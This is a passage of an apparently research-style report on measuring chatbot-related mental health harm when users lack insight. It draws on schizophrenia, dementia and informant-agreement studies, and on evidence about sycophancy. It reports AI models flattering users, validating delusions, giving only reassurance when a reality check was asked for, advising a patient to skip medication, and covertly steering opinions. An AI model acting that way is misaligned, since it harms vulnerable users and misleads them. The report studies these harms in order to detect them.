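Lysaker and colleagues then estimated the effect of poor insight, holding overall symptom severity constant. Patients with a G12 score of 5 or more rated themselves 8.63 points higher on the mental health part of a standard 12-item health questionnaire. Each 10 extra points on the full symptom scale lowered patients' self-ratings by 2.6 points, so poor insight offset the effect of about 33 points of symptoms. This holds only for symptom totals below 90. Above that, self-rated mental health was not significantly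 related to how ill the person was.

At 6 and 12 months the difference was 4.48 points. The follow-up model also adjusted for each patient's first self-rating, which already contained some of the distortion, so this smaller difference does not necessarily mean the distortion had halved.

Only 138 of the 1,431 patients, about 10%, had a G12 score of 5 or more. Their inflated answers raised the trial average by less than a point, and Lysaker and colleagues conclude that poor insight is an uncommon threat to the validity of self-reports. That conclusion is fair for estimating an average, but researchers trying to find the worst-affected chatbot users are looking for people like those 138 patients.

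The 10% figure may also be too low, because trial volunteers have agreed to be treated, and people who deny being ill are less likely to do that. In the London study by Chesney and colleagues of people with both a psychotic disorder and problems with cannabis, 13 of 62 participants (21%) scored 5 or more. The comparison in the trial also rests on averages. Among patients with intact insight, the average self-rated severity was only 0.2 points below the physicians' average rating, but individual ratings varied widely (standard deviation 1.5). Many of those patients could have disagreed with their doctors in opposite directions without changing the average.

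The pattern is also partly circular, because clinicians scoring G12 count denial of illness as poor insight. The analysis was devised after the fact, using a trial designed for another purpose, and some of its authors were employed by Alkermes, the drug company that holds the data. The jump at a score of 5 is probably too large for these problems to explain away, but the exact share of unreliable patients will differ from one group to another.

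### Why studies disagree about accuracy

A study of 601 Italian outpatients gives a still more favourable picture of self-reports. In *Insight in cognitive impairment assessed with the Cognitive Assessment Interview* (Bucci, Mucci and colleagues, 2023), clinicians interviewed each patient and an informant who knew them about the patient's problems with memory, attention and reasoning. They scored each interview from 1 to 7 for how much the problems interfered with daily life. The overall score averaged 3.00 from patients and 3.31 from informants. The two scores matched exactly in 51% of cases, the patient's account was milder in 36%, and it was more severe in 13%.

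Gwet's agreement coefficient, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.81, conventionally labelled "almost perfect". It can be that high when only half the scores match because the version Bucci and colleagues used gives partial credit for near misses, so a 3 against a 4 lowers the coefficient only slightly. Clinicians also scored the patients' interviews, so they could have partly corrected a patient's overly positive account before it reached the data.

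Rocca, Brasso and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of self-assessment of real-life functioning in schizophrenia*, avoided that second problem by having patients and caregivers answer the same questions separately. Their 618 patients came from the same Italian cohort, so this is not an independent confirmation. Agreement on relationships, everyday skills and work ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect. Their finding that only 17.6% of patients disagreed notably with their caregivers is less informative than it looks, because they counted a patient as discordant if the gap between the two ratings fell outside the range expected to contain 95% of the gaps in the sample. About 5% of patients will therefore fall outside that range in each area, however closely patients and caregivers agree. With three areas, that alone could produce a figure of about 14%.

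Most other research is less reassuring. *The Discrepancy between Subjective and Objective Evaluations of Cognitive and Functional Ability* (Harris, Blanco and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 studies and found mostly weak links between what people with schizophrenia reported and what informants or tests showed. In one of these studies, 36% of patients judged their daily functioning accurately, 40% overestimated it and 24% underestimated it. Another, limited to people with cognitive impairment, found almost no correlation (0.06) between self-rated and tested cognition.

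Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in who took part. The Italian patients had gone at least three months without a change in medication or a hospital stay for worsening symptoms, and about two thirds of those in the functioning study saw their psychiatric team at least monthly. They had heard other people's opinions of their difficulties for years. Most of their caregivers also knew their daily lives well, whereas several earlier studies relied on clinicians, who may see a patient only in a consulting room. Patients and caregivers who regularly discuss a problem, such as the patient's spending, will tend to agree about it, even if both are wrong.

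Whether a self-report seems accurate also depends on what it is compared with. A man with a bad memory who writes everything down may do poorly on a word-list test and still truthfully report few problems at home. Harris and colleagues therefore object to treating every mismatch as the patient's error, and point out that self-reports predict later hospital admissions whether or not they match the tests.

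Insight accounts for some of the rest. One small study in the review split 51 patients by their awareness of illness. Self-reported mental slips correlated with tests of memory and general ability (0.37 to 0.48) among the 24 patients with intact insight, but with none of the tests among the 27 with impaired insight. Depressed patients, by contrast, tend to rate their abilities lower than other patients do. A chatbot user who has just recovered and feels ashamed may therefore overstate how badly they were coping.

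### Judging a habit that seems to help

People asked about a chatbot are judging something they chose and often enjoy, so cannabis is a closer comparison than memory. In a study by Chesney and colleagues, a psychiatrist assessed all 62 participants as having cannabis use disorder. When asked how cannabis affected their mental health, 58% said it helped and 15% said it made it worse. But 53% wanted to use less, and 36 of the 48 who were asked about addiction agreed that they were addicted. Asking only about harm would have missed most of the people who wanted to use less.

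Fifty-eight participants also filled in a standard screening questionnaire for the disorder. It flagged 26 of the 28 who showed at least some awareness of their problem (93%), but only 14 of the 30 who showed little (47%). Some of this difference is expected, because both the awareness score and the screen were self-reports, and a person who plays down a problem on one will probably do so on the other. The real miss rate could also be higher, because the study excluded anyone who did not admit to recent cannabis use.

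Insight into psychosis was only modestly related to insight into cannabis use. Some patients knew they had a psychotic illness but saw nothing wrong with their cannabis use, while others recognised the cannabis problem but not the illness. A chatbot user who talks sensibly about past depression may likewise not recognise how the chatbot is affecting them now, so researchers have to ask about those effects specifically.

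### Anosognosia

In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the term anosognosia for patients who were unaware that a stroke had paralysed them. Clinicians now also use it for other conditions, above all Alzheimer's disease. *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?* (Hallam, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives estimates of 20% to 80% for the share of people with Alzheimer's who have it. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* (Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues, 2021), which covers only those with dementia, gives a range of 40% to 91%. Severity explains much of the spread, and method explains some. All three studies with results near 40% gave patients and informants the same questionnaire, while a study that used a semi-structured interview found a higher rate.

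According to one theory, people with Alzheimer's disease overestimate their memory because they fail to update their view of it. A healthy person who forgets an appointment notices the lapse, compares it with their view of their own memory, and revises that view. Alzheimer's disease damages recent memories first, so the revision does not last and the person goes on describing their memory as it was years ago. Researchers call this the "petrified self". The theory fits the observation that some patients admit a test went badly just after taking it but do not change their general view of themselves.

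Clinicians cannot tell from a person's calmness whether they have anosognosia or are in motivated denial. Denial is supposed to protect people from distress, but Alzheimer's patients with anosognosia are also less depressed and anxious than those without it. Cooke and colleagues tested the denial explanation in schizophrenia and found that people who reported coping by denial had neither worse insight nor less distress. The test was weak because it relied on people in denial to report their denial. Earlier studies, by contrast, had linked self-deception and avoidance to poorer insight.

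Clinicians measure anosognosia in three main ways. They can rate it themselves after talking to the patient and a caregiver, compare the patient's answers with an informant's, or compare the patient's predicted performance on a test with the result. One formula for the last of these is:

(estimated score − actual score) ÷ maximum possible score × 100

A patient who expects to remember 12 words out of 15 but remembers 3 scores 60, because the gap of 9 words is 60% of the list. One who expects 5 and remembers 3 scores about 13. The score does not depend on anyone else's opinion, but it reflects ability as well as awareness. A patient who predicts 8 every time will look overconfident after a bad performance and modest after a good one.

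Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, tried all three approaches on 27 patients, but had them rate their performance after each test instead of predicting it. Clinicians' ratings correlated fairly well with the gap between patients' and informants' answers (0.61), but only weakly with patients' misjudgement of their test results (0.16 to 0.35). Worse scores on each measure were associated with shrinkage in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, though several of these links were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the review by Hallam and colleagues, five of nine studies that looked for such links with brain structure found nothing significant, so a brain scan cannot replace asking people.

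### How far the comparison with chatbot users goes

Some features of anosognosia should carry over to users who do not recognise that a chatbot is harming them. Two long-term studies described by Cacciamani and colleagues found that patients' ratings of their own decline stayed flat while ratings by partners or other informants rose. A user's answers to a chatbot company's monthly satisfaction survey could likewise stay flat while the user got worse.

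The same research suggests that the person affected is sometimes the first to notice a problem. In one study, people who later declined reported more memory trouble than their study partners noticed until about 1.6 years before doctors could diagnose mild impairment. Brooks's repeated requests for a reality check may have been a similar early warning, which a question about doubts could have detected.

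Poor insight in chatbot users can differ from poor insight in advanced Alzheimer's in its cause and in how quickly it resolves. Many of the chatbot users in published accounts have no known brain disease. Brooks gave up his belief within half an hour, and James recognised himself in a newspaper article. Someone with advanced Alzheimer's could not retain such a realisation. Brooks and James may be unusual, since people who never recover seldom give interviews, but their cases show that insight can return quickly.

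Brooks's case may also differ in where the fault lies. In the petrified-self account, patients receive accurate feedback but don't retain it. Brooks asked for accurate feedback and, according to his lawsuit, got only reassurance from ChatGPT. Once he got an honest answer, he seems to have been able to revise his beliefs well enough. Calling him anosognosic would attribute to his brain a problem caused largely by bad information.

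The 19-year-old who skipped his antipsychotic tablets on a chatbot's advice already had a psychotic illness, and his delusions took about three months to weaken. The schizophrenia studies are a better guide to his case than Brooks's story is.

Survey timing matters more for chatbot users than for people with dementia, because a chatbot user's insight can change within days. A few short questions every two or three days are more likely to reach a user during a moment of doubt than one long questionnaire a month.

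### Asking about events and measuring insight

People with schizophrenia reported most accurately on concrete, visible things, such as personal hygiene, or work skills if they currently had a job. Harris and colleagues recommend asking about specific behaviour soon after it happens and giving examples. The questions below apply that advice to chatbot use.

| Instead of asking | Ask | Possible check |
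|---|---|---|
| Has the chatbot harmed you? | On how many nights last week did you sleep less than five hours? | Times of messages |
| Are your beliefs realistic? | Have you contacted an official or a company about something you worked out with the chatbot? | Sent emails |
| Is it affecting your health? | How many doses of your medicine have you missed since Monday? | A pill count |
| Is it affecting your relationships? | When did you last eat a meal with someone? | The other person |

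None of these questions requires the user to agree that anything is wrong. Brooks might even have been proud to say he had written to the National Security Agency. A user who is afraid of being watched may still refuse to answer, and concrete answers can mislead. In one study in the review, people who said they had carried out various financial tasks did no better on tests of financial skill than people who had not, so they may well have done the tasks, but badly.

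Researchers should measure insight alongside symptoms. An interviewer could ask whether the user has noticed any change in themselves, what they think explains it, whether the chatbot has played any part, and how they would react if someone they trusted said they were mistaken. The first two questions come almost directly from the expanded Schedule for the Assessment of Insight, and the last adapts its item on contradiction. Nobody has shown that these questions work for chatbot users, so researchers would first need to test them against a reference standard. They could then report self-ratings separately for people with better and worse insight.

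Without such a measure, an improvement can look like harm. Suppose 100 users have poor insight, and a redesigned chatbot restores good insight in 40 of them but changes nothing else. If those 40 then rated their mental health 8.63 points lower, the difference associated with poor insight in the drug trial, the average for all 100 would fall by about 3.5 points. A company that tracked only that average might go back to the old design.

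## What user ratings miss and randomised comparisons show

Chatbot companies hold far more self-reports than any clinic, because their users can rate conversations with a click. When a Claude user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the conversation along with the rating. Sharma and colleagues used this data and found that users gave higher-than-average ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

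### What Claude's users approve of

Sharma and colleagues sampled over 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 and had a language model grade each one for disempowerment potential. They then compared the share of ratings that were thumbs-up for each type of distortion with the share across all rated interactions.

| What the conversation could distort | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs of actual harm |
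|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users gave higher approval to conversations with disempowerment potential across topics, so the difference does not simply reflect people being more generous when they talk about subjects such as relationships. The extra approval disappears when someone regrets sending a message that Claude wrote, but it persists when someone adopts a false belief, the category that includes delusions.

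The right-hand column partly reflects how the conversations were graded. Signs of actual harm to values or actions often include regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Signs of a distorted belief include grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The grader was therefore bound to find unhappy users in the first group and happy users in the second. Even so, the result shows that ratings can miss serious harm, because a user who has adopted a conspiracy theory and acted on it may still rate the conversation highly.

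The people who rate conversations are also an unusual group, and Anthropic notes that they tend to rate conversations that stand out as especially good or bad. This may be why the rated sample contained signs of distorted value judgements when none were found in the main study's 1.5 million conversations. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user might give a thumbs-up for a recipe rather than for the later discussion of a conspiracy theory. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

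### When ratings become a training signal

Developers also use ratings to train models. During training, a reward signal scores the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score depends on what users like, and users like to hear that they are right, the model becomes more sycophantic, meaning it flatters people and agrees with them too readily.

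OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. One of several changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought the clicks had probably made the problem worse.

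Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company sided with the users, launched the update, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

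The users who tried the update early were in an A/B test, which compares people given a new version with people who keep the old one. Companies normally assign the groups at random, so OpenAI probably ran a sound experiment but measured the wrong outcomes. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all three. The wider problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May, about a week later.

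Training on human preferences does not always have such a strong effect. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a type of program that predicts which reply people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model rank them. Selecting the highest-ranked replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much, so the model neither reproduced users' preference for such replies nor corrected for it. Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may explain why it did not reproduce that preference.

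A developer can instead measure sycophancy directly, without asking users whether they felt flattered, and train against it. In 2026 Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance and 25% of those about relationships. It wrote training examples based on the situations where Claude was most likely to be sycophantic, and the rate in relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

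### Detecting an influence that nobody reports

Measuring a chatbot's replies does not show how they affect people. A randomised experiment can show this, even when participants do not recognise the effect, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. Researchers measure opinions or behaviour in every group, then ask participants separately whether they noticed any effect. They should ask this last, because asking "Did the chatbot sway you?" reveals what the study is about.

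In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind with GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which they could accept word by word or ignore. For 508 of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and for the other 491 it had instructions to argue the opposite.

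Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its view. Laziness explains some of this, since people who finished quickly were influenced most, but those who spent four to six minutes on their posts also leaned towards the assistant's view. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the full answer scale, this assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the assistant critical of social media shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small, but the whole task took about six minutes.

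Jakesch and colleagues then asked participants whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who already shared the assistant's view, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, noticed that they were not. Independent raters had judged that 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported its assigned side, so many participants missed an obvious slant. The share who missed it is uncertain because the question combined two judgements, and someone who thought the suggestions sensible but one-sided might have agreed.

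The evidence that people did not notice the effect on themselves is weaker. About 34% of those who shared the assistant's view, and 20% of those who did not, said it had inspired or changed their argument. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of its influence. But a rise from 35% to 45% could come from one person in ten changing their answer, so the people who were swayed might be among those who reported its influence. A better design would also ask the control group whether writing the post had changed their minds. If opinions differed between the groups but answers to that question did not, people would have failed to report the assistant's influence.

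A later study, *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), suggests why writers miss the assistant's influence. It drew on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but they spent much of their time judging the assistant's ideas, which left less time to come up with their own.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

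The clearest evidence that approval and harm can rise together comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people told a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past and discussed it over eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot was as sycophantic as leading commercial models.

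| Outcome in the live conversations | Sycophantic chatbot compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of returning with a similar question | 13% higher |

Willingness to repair fell by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. It fell further in the imagined disputes, by 1.45 and 1.03 points. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Yet participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

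Distrust did not protect people from the effects of sycophancy. In one of the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but sycophancy affected judgement about as much in both groups. A survey that finds users sceptical of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are not influencing them.

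These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the critical replies may have caused some of the gap by pushing people towards apologising. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. It is also unclear how much of the change in the live conversations was harmful, because some participants may have been in the right, and a sycophantic chatbot would have been correct to tell them so.

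### Trials that last for weeks

A single conversation cannot reveal effects that build up slowly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known longer trial, in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. People reported how lonely they felt without having to say whether ChatGPT was to blame.

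After four weeks, people who had used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who had typed. Personal topics slightly raised loneliness but lowered dependence, compared with a free choice of topic. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

Fang and colleagues adjusted even these small differences for how long each person used the chatbot, so the differences no longer reflect random assignment alone. People given the expressive voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, while those who typed averaged 4.4 minutes. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matches typical voice users with typists who were keener than most, a mismatch that random assignment should prevent.

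Participants chose how long to talk to ChatGPT, so the trial's most quoted result, that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent and saw less of other people, does not come from random assignment. A break-up in the second week, for example, could both make someone lonely and lead them to use ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot to compare against. Participants' loneliness and social contact both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain that.

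*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives a reason to keep measuring after the first session. Its experiments compared chatbot versions that sought or avoided a relationship with the user. A single conversation had no effect on emotional or social health. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood at first, but this effect shrank from session to session and brought no lasting benefit. After repeated sessions, people who had emotional conversations also had relatively worse emotional health. A company that surveyed users after their first conversation would have seen only the improvement in mood.

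*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has the strongest design so far. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. One randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks and answered questions after each session, each week and at the end. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Including a neutral chatbot and a group without one allowed researchers to separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, which the experiments by Cheng and colleagues could not do. Participants still reported their own feelings, but they did not have to know what had caused them.

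### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a more agreeable version of its chatbot. It recruits 2,000 people who have recently fallen out with a friend or relative and say they would like to make up. It randomly assigns half of them to the current version and half to the more agreeable one, then checks on them two weeks later.

| | Current version | Agreeable version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
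| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Contacted the other person to make peace | 400 | 320 |
| Said the chatbot had made the quarrel worse | 30 | 28 |

If satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.07. The rise of 0.4 is almost six times that, so the new version is clearly more popular. It also reduced the share of people who got in touch by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 12). The number of people who report harm is nearly the same in both groups.

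A survey of the agreeable group could not have found this effect. Of the 680 people in that group who did not get in touch, about 600 would probably have stayed silent even if they had used the current version. The other 80 or so cannot know that they would have got in touch if they had used it. If asked why they didn't, they will probably say that their friend was in the wrong, and they may sincerely believe it.

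The company recruited only people who hoped for a reconciliation, so it can judge the result by what participants themselves wanted before the trial. This matters because reconciling is not always in a person's interest, and a chatbot that discouraged someone from contacting a violent former partner would be helping them. The company would still need to check that participants who changed their minds had not learned something new and alarming about the other person.

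### Harms that trials cannot reach

The most serious harms are the hardest to study in randomised comparisons. No ethics committee should let researchers give someone with early signs of psychosis a chatbot instructed to confirm their delusions. Even with ordinary volunteers, researchers avoid the worst topics. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes quarrels to limit distress. Trial participants also tend to use chatbots lightly. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, whereas Brooks spent more than ten hours.

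Trials also end too early. Three or four weeks would have been enough to observe Brooks's whole episode, but the median length of chatbot use in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed was a year. Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, but about a year later only 439 replied to a second survey. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. It did not assign anyone to use the app, so unhappiness may have led people to use it. The 743 who did not reply may also have been doing much worse or much better than those who did, and a statistical correction can only estimate which.

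Rare harm is also hard to detect in an average. Suppose a new version severely harms one extra user in every 1,000, lowering that person's well-being by 40 points on a 100-point scale. The average falls by 0.04 points. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 0.45, more than ten times the effect. There is also a 37% chance that nobody in the new-version group suffers the extra harm.

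Counting severe cases directly is better, but it takes a very large trial. If such harm normally affects one user in 1,000 and the new version doubles the rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Most universities could not run a trial that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. The company would also need a way to recognise a severe case without relying on the user to report it.

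Such a trial does not have to make anyone's chatbot worse. A company that has built a less sycophantic version could release it to a random half of its users first and compare them with the half still waiting. If the old version was causing harm, the half with the new one should have fewer cases. Researchers could also include heavy and vulnerable users, since the trial offers them a possible improvement. They would still need a plan to help anyone in danger in either group, and a rule for stopping early if one version proved clearly safer.

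### Questions that do not require users to see harm

Surveys are the easiest way to learn how people feel and what they believe, and they are more useful in a randomised trial than on their own. If people in both groups understate their loneliness by the same amount, the difference between the groups is still correct.

Randomised comparisons of self-reported feelings can mislead if the chatbot changes how people answer. A man whose chatbot has persuaded him that genius requires isolation may say he is less lonely even though he is seeing fewer people. Researchers should therefore ask about specific events, such as shared meals, as well as feelings.

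People can also report on the chatbot's conduct. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. The highly sycophantic ones scored 2.32 standard deviations higher overall. The gap was 2.17 for uncritical agreement but only 0.46 for excitement, so questions about agreement are much better for telling the two apart than questions about excitement.

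This seems to conflict with the finding that people call sycophantic chatbots objective. Perhaps people can recognise constant agreement when asked about it, but otherwise don't think of it as bias. Someone with a firm delusion may still deny that the agreement was uncritical, because they think it was deserved. Asking how often the chatbot disagreed with them would be safer, because they can answer without deciding whether it should have.

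Researchers can also ask about hypothetical choices. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws on the same four-week trial as Fang and colleagues, asked participants whether they would turn to an AI, and whether they would turn to a person, in each of a series of scenarios. Using ChatGPT shifted their preferences even when they had not chosen to use it for support. Asking about AI and people separately is useful because someone can come to rely on a chatbot without giving up their friends.

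The sample questions below use these approaches. Researchers would ask the last question only at the end of the trial, and the others both before it and at the end.

| What to measure | Sample question | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of belief | How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that your theory is correct? | Confidence rises more in one group, with no new evidence |
| The chatbot's conduct | In your last five conversations, how often did the chatbot tell you that you were wrong? | The answer is almost always "never" |
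| Choice of support | If you had bad news tonight, would you tell a friend? Would you tell a chatbot? | Fewer people in one group would tell a friend |
| Intentions | How likely are you to apologise to this person in the next week? | The likelihood falls in people who had wanted to make up |
| Noticing | Has anything changed your mind about this in the past month? If so, what? | The groups' beliefs differ, but few people mention the chatbot |

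Researchers should use the same wording for every group and leave out phrases such as "because of the chatbot", which require people to identify a cause as well as describe a change. Any group without a chatbot would answer questions about chatbots only where they apply. The question about what people noticed does not mention the chatbot, so people who name it have made the connection themselves. People who name something else, such as a friend's cold reply to a message the chatbot wrote, may have given researchers a lead.

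## Asking relatives and other informants

People close to a user can report harm that the user denies, but the value of their answers depends on how much they see of the user's life and on what the researcher asks them. In May 2025, for example, four of Allan Brooks's old friends were enthusiastic about his new mathematics, while his brother suspected mania. A researcher who spoke only to the friends would have recorded a good outcome.

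### How far two people agree about one of them

Much of the evidence comes from research on children and teenagers, because parents and teachers often fill in questionnaires about them. Pedersen, Jozefiak and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children*, report that a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 341 studies found an average correlation of 0.28 between different people's ratings of the same young person's mental health. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, report that an earlier meta-analysis of 119 studies found the same average.

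A correlation of 0.28 is low. Suppose 1,000 teenagers and their parents each rate the teenagers' problems, and a researcher lists the 100 highest-scoring teenagers from each set of ratings. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 21 names will appear on both lists, compared with 10 by chance.

Reports about adults agree better. In 2005 Achenbach and colleagues at the University of Vermont searched 51,000 journal articles for correlations between adults' reports on their own mental health and reports by people who knew them, and found usable ones in only 108. *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology*, a summary from ASEBA, the organisation behind a widely used set of questionnaires, gives the averages. When both people answered matching questionnaires, the correlation was 0.43 for inner problems such as anxiety, 0.44 for outward ones such as aggression, and 0.68 for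 substance use. When the questionnaires differed, it was 0.30. *Collateral reports and cross-informant agreement about adult psychopathology in 14 societies* later found an average of 0.47 among 8,302 adults. At that correlation, the two lists of 100 would share about 31 names.

The encouraging figure for substance use may not apply to heavy chatbot use, even though both are habits. Relatives can notice empty bottles or the smell of alcohol, but someone deep in a delusional conversation looks like anyone else using a phone.

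In the 341 studies of young people, agreement was slightly higher for outward behaviour (0.30) than for inner problems (0.25). It was also higher between people who saw the child in the same setting, such as a mother and father, than between a parent and a teacher. In the Vermont analysis of adults, the visibility of a problem hardly changed the correlation, but it can change how much informants report. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *The Application of the Adult Self-Report and the Adult Behavior Checklist Form*, compared 838 Chinese adults' answers with those of their spouses. On average, the adults scored themselves 7.47 for inner problems, while their spouses scored them 4.10. The averages for outward problems were much closer, at 5.67 and 4.53. Women reported more inner problems than men, but spouses rated women and men about the same, so husbands may have missed much of their wives'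 distress.

Informants can therefore understate a problem as well as reveal one. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Associations of Anxiety and Depression and Hypomanic Traits with Self-Informant Discrepancies*, interviewed 217 adults newly diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and, separately, one parent of each. 84% of patients rated their inattention over the past six months higher than their parent did, and only 5% rated it lower. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was poor throughout. It was highest for childhood hyperactivity (0.29), which is easy to see and which most of the parents had presumably seen at home, and lowest for how much the disorder disrupted adult life (0.06).

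Some of this gap probably reflects who took part. These adults had gone to a clinic about their symptoms, and the more anxious ones differed more from their parents about hyperactivity, which could mean that they overstated it. Even so, the study gives reason for caution about the discrepancy score, which is the informant's rating minus the person's own rating on the same questionnaire. Dementia researchers usually treat a high score for problems as a sign of poor insight. Most of these ADHD patients would get a negative score, as would a chatbot user who hides his fear from his wife. A score near zero can mean that both people see the problem or that neither does.

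Low agreement between self-reports and informant reports doesn't show who is right. For *Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults*, Krejčí, Matušková and colleagues (2025) had 127 memory clinic patients without dementia and their informants fill in the same checklist of changes in mood and behaviour. The patients also took a full set of cognitive tests, which provided an independent check on both sets of ratings. Informants' ratings were significantly related to test results in 10 of 36 analyses, and patients' own ratings in one. Informants had apparently noticed changes linked to cognitive decline that patients had not reported. But the tests measured memory and thinking, so the patients may still have been the better judges of their own moods.

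Agreement also varies so much between groups that researchers cannot borrow a figure from another field, so they will have to measure how well the partners of chatbot users detect harm from chatbots. *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* (Giannakopoulos and Prassou, 2026) pooled seven studies of teenagers and their caregivers and found an average correlation of 0.33 for inattention, but estimated that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from −0.07 to 0.64.

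### How informants' own lives affect their answers

Dementia researchers have studied the biases of informants most closely, because many of their patients eventually cannot answer for themselves. For *Quality of life in dementia* (Arons, Krabbe and colleagues, 2013), interviewers questioned 175 people with dementia and their caregivers separately, three times over a year. Patients and caregivers each rated the patient's health in two ways, and caregivers also rated their own health in both ways. They marked a point on a line from 0, the worst health imaginable, to 100, the best. They also answered more concrete questions about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and the researchers converted the answers to a score on which 100 is full health.

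| | Single overall mark | Concrete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' average rating of themselves | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| Caregivers' average rating of the patients | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| Correlation between a caregiver's rating of the patient and of themselves, at 0, 6 and 12 months | 0.25, 0.43, 0.20 | 0.11, 0.13, 0.12 (none significant) |
| Agreement between patient and caregiver (intraclass correlation), at 0, 6 and 12 months | 0.18, 0.22, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.46, 0.51 |

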